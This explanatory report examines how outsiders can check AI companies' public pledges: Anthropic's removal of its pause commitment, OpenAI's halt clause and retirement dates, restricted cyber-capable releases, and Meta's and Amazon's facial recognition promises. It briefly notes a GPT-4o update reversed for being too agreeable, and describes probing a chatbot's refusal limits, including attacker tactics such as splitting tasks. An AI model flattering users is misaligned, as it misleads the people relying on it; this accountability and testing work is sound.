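Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set the safeguards that had to be in place before the company's models reached each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

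According to the wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's AI grew faster than the company's ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures. Greater capability alone would not trigger a pause, because Anthropic could avoid one by having its safeguards ready in time. This gave the company a reason to start work on them early. It also made it difficult for outsiders to judge whether a pause was required, since they would need to know about both the model and the readiness of the safeguards.

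Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It instead provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore does not require a pause in a close race, when a company has the strongest commercial reason to skip one. The size of a lead is also a matter of judgement, and outsiders cannot see the unreleased models they would need to compare.

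Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. The argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead and build the same dangerous systems. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This has some merit, because outsiders can examine the claims in a risk report now, whereas they learn almost nothing from a pledge that nobody has yet triggered.

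In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. thezvi also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

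The competition argument also has a weakness, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and anyone could have predicted that a pause would help them. Presumably what changed was how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing and how likely others seemed to follow. The evidence on whether others would follow is mixed, since GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic could reply that neither the policies nor the laws would make a less careful rival pause when Anthropic did.

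Anthropic has not said that the condition for a pause had been met by February 2026. If the condition had not been met, the company withdrew its promise without breaking it. The critics' complaint still holds in a weaker form, because a promise offers little assurance if the company can cancel it shortly before keeping it becomes burdensome.

About five months after the removal, Anthropic suspended some of its reinforcement learning, and in November it postponed a pretraining run. OpenAI's halt clause was still in force, but the company did less than an ordinary reader of the clause would have expected. In these two cases, at least, the text of the pledge was a poor predictor of what the company would do.

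### How to compare two versions of a pledge

An investigator needs a dated copy of each version of a company's policy, either from the company's own archive or from a service such as the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by listing the versions of its policy on its website with the date each took effect. It had issued eight versions by 26 May 2026, four of them within about three months.

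For several versions of the policy, Anthropic also supplies a redline, a copy with every change marked. It lists none for version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. The omission is probably innocent, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but readers have to compare the texts by hand for the most important revision in the policy's history.

Companies' own change logs are useful, though they can mislead. OpenAI's log for 2025 has 12 entries and openly records the removal of persuasion. In another entry, OpenAI describes a change as a move to "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what other available systems already pose. But the 2023 text has no exception for what rivals do, so the change gave OpenAI a new right to adjust its safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system that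 poses such a danger without comparable safeguards, judge that adjusting its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

The log has no entry for the change from the 2023 promise of independent audits to an offer of outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted. OpenAI called the entries "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. It is safer to compare the clauses on the threshold, the test, the response and who decides before consulting the log. A company that replaces "will" with "may" or "expect to" has given up an obligation, even if its policy still covers the subject.

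The investigator can then compare the date of each amendment with the date the condition was met. OpenAI adopted its current hacking threshold about 16 months before the evaluations of Astra, so it can hardly have written the wording to suit that model. But it announced the rewrite 11 days after telling the public about Astra. An amendment made at that stage deserves more suspicion, because the company already knows which wording would excuse its conduct. To its credit, OpenAI left the old text in place, so critics could still measure its conduct against the halt clause.

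A company that amends a pledge before a model reaches the threshold may still be evading the pledge. Outsiders learn that a model has reached a threshold when the company announces it, but staff may have expected the result for months. Suppose Northgate drops its pledge about bank hacking in March and announces in September that a model can hack banks. In the public record, the amendment came six months before the model reached the threshold. If an internal forecast from February predicted the September result, Northgate removed the promise because it was about to apply.

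### Scoring companies on what they promised

Some researchers have tried to assess many commitments at once. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Both rely heavily on what companies make public, which limits what readers can conclude from the scores.

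Suppose a scorer has a list of ten safety measures and gives a point for each one she can confirm from public documents. Northgate carries out eight but publishes evidence of only four, so it scores 40%. A rival carries out five and publishes evidence of all five, so it scores 50% despite doing less. The problem is worst for measures that companies have good reasons to keep private, such as how they protect a model's weights from theft. A low score there could mean that a company's security is poor or that it is sensibly keeping the details private.

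Such scores are still worth having, because disclosure is valuable in itself and scorers can see directly whether a company published what it promised. Promises to halt training are harder to check because the important evidence is inside the company.

A reader also cannot turn a score into the chance that a company will keep a promise to pause. A score of 80% might mean that a company has published policies, run tests and supported research, none of which required it to stop anything. To estimate how often companies keep their pledges to pause, a researcher would need to count the pledges whose conditions had been met and find out how many of those the companies kept.

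For the two pledges described here, the first count is very small. Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated as Critical, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment without announcing that it had ever applied. A simple formula for estimating a rate from very few cases, which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little one case can establish:

estimated rate = (pledges kept + 1) / (pledges triggered + 2)

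The estimate is 2/3 (67%) if OpenAI kept its pledge over Astra and 1/3 (33%) if it did not, and the evidence about Astra does not establish which case applies. Both estimates are very uncertain. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, as the formula assumes, the 95% range is about 16% to 99% in the first case and about 1% to 84% in the second.

Withdrawn pledges would distort the estimate even with many more cases. In a hypothetical example, ten companies promise to pause, and four of them later build a model that meets their condition. Two of the four pause, and the other two carry on, having deleted their promises a month earlier. A researcher who counts only the promises still in force when the condition is met will report that companies kept two out of two. Counting the promises as originally made gives two out of four.

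## Retired and restricted products: checking dates and testing access from outside

Outsiders can check a promise to withdraw a product far more easily than a promise to halt training. Anyone with an account can see whether a model is still available, and developers publish enough retirement dates for outsiders to compare them with when models were actually withdrawn.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

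OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for most users, who got no advance notice. Willison wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. The next day, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers to the paid Plus plan would get GPT-4o back and that the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to support it. On 12 August he promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

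OpenAI is much more likely to have changed its mind about retiring GPT-4o than to have staged a sham retirement, although in both cases it would have withdrawn the model and then restored it. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to choose a suitable model for each question, so that people would not have to pick from a confusing list. Restoring GPT-4o brought the list back, and a company that had planned to do this is unlikely to have built its launch around removing the list.

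The second retirement happened on the stated day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and its *Model Release Notes* record the removal on that date.

It is more doubtful that users got the "plenty of notice" Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* cited that promise when it reported the January announcement, which gave users 15 days. Four months later, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days and users of another model, o3, 90 days. OpenAI's policy for outside programmers allows about two weeks' notice for preview models, which it advises them not to rely on for critical work. GPT-4o's users got one day more than that, despite the chief executive's personal assurance. Altman had not named a number of days, so nobody can prove he broke his promise, but most people who read it would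 have expected longer.

OpenAI explained the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which fits Altman's statement that the decision would depend on usage. But the percentage may understate demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if it counted everyone on ChatGPT, most of the people in the total could not have chosen GPT-4o. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so even 0.1% could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

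The retirement also had exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. The API did not change. ChatGPT's voice and image features also stayed, and OpenAI said they used "a similar base model" to GPT-4o but were different models. A tester on 14 February could therefore have found GPT-4o missing from an ordinary chat but available in a company's Custom GPT and through the API, and these results would have been consistent with OpenAI's statements.

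OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's page of upcoming API shutdowns lists the notice date as 14 October 2026, three months before the removal. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, from 11 June to 11 December.

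OpenAI may have had a compliance reason for the shorter notice, or it may class these versions of GPT-4o as specialised variants, for which it promises only three months' notice. It may also have adopted the six-month minimum after 14 October. An archived copy of the page from that day would show whether the promise was already there.

### How to check a retirement date

An investigator needs dated copies of retirement notices, as she does of safety policies. OpenAI's help page on GPT-4o gives its date only as "4 days ago", so she can't work out the actual date from a copy unless she knows when it was made. She also has to look up the retirement date for each product separately, because OpenAI can remove a model from ChatGPT long before removing it from the API.

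| Model | Notice of leaving ChatGPT | Date of leaving ChatGPT | API shutdown listed in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Unknown | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | About three months ahead | Stated as 5 June 2026, recorded on 12 June | None |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | Stated as 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
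| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 or earlier | 14 October 2026 or soon after | None |

OpenAI uses "deprecated" in two senses, which can also mislead someone checking dates. In its API documentation, a model is "deprecated" once OpenAI has announced its retirement, even though customers can still use it, and "shutdown" once the standard API stops accepting requests for it. But the help page describes GPT-4o as "deprecated in ChatGPT" on the day it disappeared from the product.

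OpenAI seems to have removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT about a week late. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gave 5 June 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.2 Thinking, one of three versions. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a log of changes to the app, includes OpenAI's release note of 12 June, which covers all three. OpenAI may have removed the model late so that it could retire the versions together, or it may have removed it on time and written the note late. Anyone who had tried to select the model on 6 June could have found out which. A week's delay to a routine retirement is harmless, but the same uncertainty about a dangerous model would matter a good deal.

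The notice for GPT-5.5 is even less definite. In its note of 14 October, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI says it is "retiring" GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, its Work product and its coding tool, Codex, but gives no separate date for the removal. OpenAI may have removed the model that day, with no more warning than GPT-4o's users had in August 2025, or it may have warned people elsewhere.

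The note left API access unchanged, and five weeks later the main GPT-5.5 model was still not on the list of API shutdowns. On 30 October OpenAI also told approved life-science customers that they could keep using a specialised version called GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. OpenAI has therefore retired GPT-5.5 from the ordinary ChatGPT menu, but not from its business as a whole.

Opening an old conversation is a poor test of whether a model has been retired. When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it moves existing conversations to a newer model, so the chat still works and contains the old model's replies. A better test is to look for the old model's name in the menu and try to start a new conversation with it.

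Checking the API is easier to automate. OpenAI lets programs request a list of available models, and an entry can include a shutdown date. An investigator could save that list every morning and send each model one short question. She could then see when each model stopped responding and whether the company had quietly moved its shutdown date.

The test plan has to list any announced exceptions before testing starts. OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, gives 11 December as the end date for ChatGPT's two older voice modes in a notice dated 10 November 2026. Video and screen sharing will keep using one of those modes until the newer voice model supports them, so hearing the old voice in a video call on 12 December would be consistent with the announcement.

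### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

A restricted release is harder to check because most people were never meant to have access. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its technical report said that the jump in the model's capabilities had led Anthropic "to decide not to make it generally available". On a separate page, Anthropic offered the model as a "gated research preview" to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

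On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this as a sharp turn, reporting that Anthropic had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards less than three months before it released a public version.

Anthropic's fuller statement in April makes the release of Fable 5 look much less like a reversal and more like the company carrying out its stated plan. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes the company as saying that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" safely. Anthropic called Fable 5 a Mythos-class model and shipped it with safeguards meant to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A companion model, Mythos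 5, had some of those safeguards lifted and went to those who already had Mythos Preview.

Most readers would have taken "eventual" to mean a distant goal, but Anthropic reached it in about two months. If its managers already had a June release in mind in April, the word was misleading even though the sentence was true. A hospital's security staff, for instance, might have scheduled repairs for the autumn, believing the public would not have such a model before then. But Anthropic may have had no date in April and made quicker progress on safeguards than it expected.

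The verdict also depends on whether Fable 5 was a new model. If it was Mythos Preview with filters and a new name, then Anthropic released a restricted version of the model it had said it did not plan to release. An outsider can't tell from the names alone and would want to compare the two models' answers, but only Glasswing's participants and Anthropic's staff could have collected answers from Mythos Preview.

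### A suspension ordered by the government

Three days after the release, Fable 5 stopped working for every customer. An outside tester would have seen the same result if Anthropic had lost confidence in its safeguards, suffered a technical failure or decided to retire the model.

Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to act. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

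According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, the directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled access for all customers. Anthropic said it had to do this to ensure that it complied, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality in one evening. The government therefore caused the suspension but did not order Anthropic to cut off American customers.

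Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in blaming somebody else for the outage. But inventing a government order would have been reckless, since officials could have denied it the same day. Both models later came back, as the timeline of the dispute in *Fable's Return and Fallout* shows. The episode provides little evidence about whether Anthropic meant its June announcement, because the company offered the model as promised until an outside authority intervened.

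### Who received OpenAI's hacking models

Axios reported at the start of September 2026 that OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI said in its launch post that it planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Daybreak already had two levels. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 7 August approved defenders had been able to use general-purpose models through Daybreak Blue for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red required separate approval and offered specially trained models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which customers could use to test whether an attack worked on systems they had permission to attack.

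On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and told users to set up Daybreak access first. The model's listed uses include reproducing software flaws in an authorised test environment. The release looks like the expansion OpenAI described in September, so it is little evidence of a reversal. The changelog leaves out how many organisations received GPT-6 Cyber, which ones, and whether the model was a version of Astra.

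OpenAI also announced that day that it would shut down an older hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview. OpenAI names a specific replacement for most models on its shutdown list, but for this one it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", because customers have different levels of approval. Two customers who follow this advice could end up with different models, and neither would know which one the other had received.

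"A small group" and "approved defenders" are too vague for anyone to tell when OpenAI has exceeded them. If OpenAI had promised to give Astra's full abilities to no more than 50 organisations until the end of the year, an auditor with the customer list could have checked the promise in an afternoon. OpenAI may have good security reasons for hiding the organisations' names, but those reasons don't apply to publishing the number.

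### Testing a limit with prompts

Companies also announce limits on what a model will do for people who already have access. Suppose Northgate announces on 1 May that its chatbot no longer helps users break into computers. An investigator can test this by repeatedly asking for such help and counting how many replies provide it.

She needs a baseline, so in April she sends 100 different requests, and the chatbot helps with 62. In May, after the announcement, she sends the same 100 and it helps with six. The limit has made a large difference, but it is incomplete. Her results would support a claim by Northgate that it had "reduced" this kind of help, but a single clear failure would be enough to contradict a claim that it had "blocked" it.

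Without the April test, she might have overestimated the effect of the new limit. The chatbot might already have been refusing 94 of the requests, in which case the announced limit would have changed almost nothing.

She should also send harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a firewall works. If the chatbot refuses those too, Northgate may have imposed a broader limit than it announced, or the service may be faulty. The people who score the replies should not know which month each came from, because they could easily judge borderline answers to fit what they expect.

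Some restrictions depend on who the user is. To test a programme like Daybreak, an investigator would need one account with approval and one without. Age limits can be harder to test. OpenAI has introduced software in most countries that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, so a tester cannot enter a false birth date and assume that the service will treat her as a child. She might have to use the account for a while first, and a failed test could mean that the age prediction was wrong, not that the restrictions on minors had failed.

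The published results also go out of date. Once Northgate has read the six successful requests, it can block little more than those exact wordings. A second test should therefore repeat the original requests, to see whether the company responded, and add new ones, to see whether it fixed the underlying problem.

### What a clean test can establish

If all 300 of her requests had failed to get forbidden help, that would be good evidence that the limit works most of the time, but it wouldn't show that the limit always works.

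Call the true failure rate *p*, meaning the chance that a request gets past the limit. The chance that one request is refused is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* are refused is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce a completely clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

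When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

For 300 clean tests the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact formula gives 0.99%). For 30 clean tests it is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests. A limit that passed all 300 tests could still fail 1% of the time, which would let through 10,000 requests a day if users sent Northgate a million forbidden requests daily.

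The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such 300-request tests would turn up a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance, the investigator would also need to say how likely she thought each possible rate was before the test.

The independence assumption often fails. If she writes ten requests and sends each one 30 times, she gets 300 replies but tests only ten wordings. If the wording almost entirely determines whether the limit holds, her evidence is closer to ten tests than to 300, and the exact bound for ten clean tests is about 26%.

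The bound also applies only to the kind of request she sent. Real attackers try different languages, split a task into innocent-looking parts and share the tricks that work. The failure rate could be below 1% for straightforward requests and still be far higher for people who have practised.

### Detecting a substituted model

Testing becomes harder when a company might serve one model under another's name. The company could keep a supposedly retired model in use by relabelling it, or save money by sending customers' requests to a cheaper model.

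The model behind a name sometimes changes. In OpenAI's API, the name chat-latest directs requests to a recent ChatGPT model, and the company openly changed which model that was in June, August and October 2026. An undisclosed change would be hard to spot from one or two replies, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Statistical tests deal with this by comparing many replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a user asks for a random animal, two models may both sometimes answer "fox", but probably not equally often.

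Suppose an investigator asks Northgate's model for a random animal 200 times in March, and it answers "fox" 60 times (30%). She repeats the test in June under the same settings and gets "fox" 30 times (15%). To see whether chance could explain the drop, she can pool all 400 replies, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and record the difference in the percentage of "fox" replies. If she does this thousands of times, a difference of at least 15 percentage points would come up in only about five of every 10,000 shuffles, so she can be fairly confident that something changed between March and June.

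The investigator would get a stronger test by using many questions and comparing whole replies. A computer scores the similarity of each pair of replies, and she compares the average score for pairs from the same month with the average for pairs from different months. If the model is the same, the two averages should be about equal. She can use the same shuffling procedure to judge any difference.

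Some APIs make this easier by returning log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to particular tokens. With one request in each month, the investigator could see that "fox" had a probability of 0.30 in March and 0.15 in June, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. OpenAI does not provide log probabilities for Astra or let customers change the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, so the investigator has to estimate the probabilities by counting replies.

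Smaller differences take more replies to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 120 replies in each sample. Detecting a drop from 30% to 28% requires about 8,000 in each. If a provider substituted another model for only a tenth of its requests, the first difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and detecting it would require over 100 times as many replies.

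Repeated testing also causes false alarms. An investigator who tests an unchanged model every day for 100 days at the 5% significance level should expect about five results that look like a substitution. She should use a stricter threshold or collect a fresh sample before accusing anyone.

A real change in a product's replies doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has switched models. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in the software that prepares images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and it advised customers who used images to repeat their evaluations. The models' names stayed the same and their weights may have too, but a good test on images would have detected the change. In January 2026 the company accidentally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent on some questions, then restored it on 4 February. A tester who noticed the drop in quality in January might easily have suspected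 that OpenAI had switched to a cheaper model.

A single model name can refer to several versions. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable, and changed its instructions again in May. An investigator looking for GPT-4o under a new name would have to decide which version to look for.

She would also have to collect her samples before the company withdraws the model. GPT-4o is scheduled to remain available through the API until 14 January 2027, so a tester can collect a reference set before then and compare it with any later product that seems similar. Nobody outside Glasswing and Anthropic could collect one for Mythos Preview. Even with a reference set, a difference in replies would not prove that Fable 5 was built from scratch, because further training and new safeguards can change them considerably.

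### Customers and staff beyond a tester's reach

A model can remain in use even when every public test shows that it is unavailable. OpenAI's documentation states that some developers may be able to arrange "dedicated capacity" and keep using a model after its shutdown date. An investigator who requests GPT-4o on 15 January 2027 and gets an error message will know that the standard API has stopped serving it, but a large company could still be using it under a private contract.

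Tests from outside reveal even less about whether a developer's own staff still use a model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers in June, the directive barred its foreign employees from using them, but customers could not tell whether its American employees kept using them. A company may also keep using a retired model to produce training data or test later models without contradicting an announcement about customers' access.

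Tests can sometimes provide evidence about what a company knew. If Northgate's new limit works in May and fails in August, its engineers may have broken it by mistake in between. If it fails on 60 of 100 simple requests within an hour of the announcement, Northgate's staff could have found the problem with an hour of testing beforehand. Either they did not check, or they checked and the company made the claim anyway. A tester cannot tell which from the replies, but the early failure gives her good reason to ask for the company's own test results from the week before the announcement.

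## Internal documents that became public

Developers rarely give outsiders test results or schedules on request. The public usually sees a company's internal records when an employee leaks a memo, a lawsuit forces the company to produce its files, or a customer publishes its own record of a deal. That customer is often a government agency, which may be required to list what it uses.

No internal memo about the 2026 training pauses seems to have become public. The fullest comparisons between announcements and later records concern facial recognition, an older AI product that Meta, Amazon and IBM each publicly cut back in 2020 or 2021. Reporters and campaigners have since had years to look for records that conflict with those announcements.

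### What to establish about a document

Suppose Northgate announces in March that it is retiring a chatbot, and a reporter later obtains a page headed "Chatbot relaunch, September". She first needs to know where the page came from. Her source may have copied it from the company's system, retyped it from memory or made it up. The original file usually carries hidden data about its author and editing history, but anyone with suitable software can alter this data. A detail on the page that outsiders did not know, such as a code name, is better evidence if it later appears in something the company released.

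She also needs to know when the document was written, because one written after the announcement may only reflect a change of mind. The date on a file or web page is sometimes wrong or is that of the last edit, so she should look for events in the text that she can date independently.

It also matters who wrote the page and whether anyone had agreed to it. A product manager can write a relaunch proposal that no executive reads. An options paper may describe the relaunch alongside three alternatives, and a draft may contain a sentence that the writer's boss later cut. Decisions tend to leave traces in other records, because somebody has to assign staff, book computers and set aside money. If the reporter also finds a September budget for the chatbot, the page is much more likely to describe a plan.

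In the facial recognition cases, the dates limit what the records can show.

| Company | Announcement | Later record | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2021: end of face recognition on Facebook | Memo of May 2025 about face recognition in smart glasses | 3½ years |
| Amazon | June 2020: one-year halt to police use of its facial recognition | US Justice Department list that includes an FBI project, January 2024 | About 3½ years |
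| IBM | June 2020: no longer offers "general purpose" facial recognition | UK Home Office contracts of August 2020 and summer 2023 | 2 months and 3 years |

A plan that appears three years after a promise is weak evidence of what the company intended when it made the promise. Only IBM's first contract came soon enough after a promise to be useful evidence of the company's original intent.

### Facebook's photo tagging and Meta's glasses

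In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Meta was "shutting down the Face Recognition system on Facebook", which had suggested names for the people in users' photographs. Meta would also delete more than a billion people's templates, the data its software used to recognise them. *Facebook to end use of its facial recognition system*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, described this as part of a company-wide move to limit the technology. A reader could easily have concluded that Meta was giving up facial recognition.

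Pesenti, then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, had not gone that far. ID Tech Wire's *Citing societal concerns, Facebook dials back facial recognition* quotes him calling recognition "particularly valuable" when it happens on a person's own device, and saying Meta would keep exploring this for its "future computing platforms and devices", a description that fits smart glasses well.

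In February 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal Meta memo about Name Tag, a feature that would let people wearing the company's glasses identify whoever they were looking at. Straight Arrow News' *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses* dates the memo to May, presumably May 2025. The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* reports that Meta's staff wrote that they would launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups they expected to attack the company would be busy with other concerns. Meta replied that it was still "thinking through the options".

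The line about distracted critics is embarrassing, but it concerns the timing of a launch and does not show that Meta broke its word. Pesenti's wording did not rule out facial recognition in glasses. The closest thing to a conflict is his promise, elsewhere in the post, to give people "transparency and control over whether they are automatically recognized". PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that engineers had considered two versions of Name Tag. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

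The broader version would be hard to reconcile with the 2021 promise, because a stranger on a train has no control over whether someone else's glasses recognise her unless Meta asks her first. Meta could answer that Pesenti was writing about uses such as identity checks. It had also not released either version.

The memo also seems inconsistent with Meta's reply to it. The words "we will launch" suggest that staff had already decided, while Meta replied that it was still thinking through the options. But the two statements were made about nine months apart. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that staff had intended to introduce Name Tag at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public, and Particle.news' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray‑Ban Smart Glasses* reports that this did not happen. Since Meta had already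 dropped one part of the plan, its claim to be undecided about the rest is easier to believe.

On 4 June WIRED reported that it had found inactive facial recognition code in the Meta AI app, which connects Meta's smart glasses to a phone. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was on 50 million phones. If Meta had switched it on, the code would have turned photographs of faces into biometric signatures and compared them with a database on the phone. It would also have cropped and stored the faces it failed to match.

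This discovery is good evidence that the memo was genuine, because whoever leaked it could not have planted Name Tag code in Meta's own app. It also shows that engineers had already built a good part of the project. Still, companies often ship unfinished features in an app before deciding whether to turn them on.

Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, told WIRED that Meta had made "no final decision" and that it could not explain how the feature would work because "the feature does not exist". The latter claim is true if a feature is something customers can use, but anyone who had not read about the code would have taken it to mean that Meta had not built the feature.

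According to PetaPixel, Meta also declined to answer ten questions, including whether it had already created the database of face profiles. An answer to that question would have been better evidence of Meta's plans than its removal of the code. A company that had built the database would have been close to a launch, but a company that wants to finish the work in secret is about as likely to delete the code as one that has dropped the idea.

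### Amazon's moratorium on police use

Amazon's short June 2020 post *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced a halt, in broad terms, to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Amazon would still let certain organisations use Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. Computer Weekly notes that Amazon extended the halt indefinitely in May 2021 without explanation.

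By 2022 Amazon was describing the halt to its shareholders more narrowly, as applying to the use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature" by "police departments" and "in connection with criminal investigations". Each of these phrases leaves out uses that an ordinary reader of the 2020 post would have thought Amazon had stopped.

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported an entry for "Project Tyr" in the department's inventory of AI projects, which US agencies have to publish. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of customising Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention faces.

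The inventory's web page was dated October 2013, seven years before the presidential order that created such inventories, so the date could not show when the project was added. FedScoop found that a combined federal list posted in September 2023 did not include the project. The Justice Department therefore probably added the entry between then and January 2024.

Amazon answered that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false", because Rekognition has many functions that don't involve comparing faces. The entry did not prove a breach, but neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said that supplying Rekognition to the department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken its promise. He took the promise to cover law enforcement in general, which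 is a natural reading of the 2020 post but not of the version Amazon gave in its reply.

A later entry is a better test of the wording because it clearly concerns faces. In February 2026 FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the US Marshals Service was considering Rekognition for its prisoner records. The software would index the faces already on file and check each new arrival against them, to keep staff from creating two records for one person. The narrower wording probably allows this, although it looks like police use of facial recognition. The Marshals Service is a federal agency rather than a police department, and searching for duplicate records is not obviously part of a criminal investigation. The company did not comment on whether the moratorium applied, and the Marshals had not yet started using the system.

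AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, repeats the narrow moratorium in its 2026 service terms. The same terms set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, the agency must publicly describe how it uses the technology, and AWS offers an FBI statement as a model. These rules would rarely apply if the moratorium covered every such agency. AWS may be keeping them for when the moratorium ends, or it may think the moratorium doesn't cover federal agencies. The FBI example makes the second explanation seem slightly more likely.

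This evidence doesn't settle what Amazon intended in June 2020. The company may have meant the narrow version from the start and summarised it carelessly, or it may have meant what it wrote and later retreated without announcing it. A copy of the AWS terms from that month would help, because Amazon's lawyers presumably had to turn the post into a rule for customers within days.

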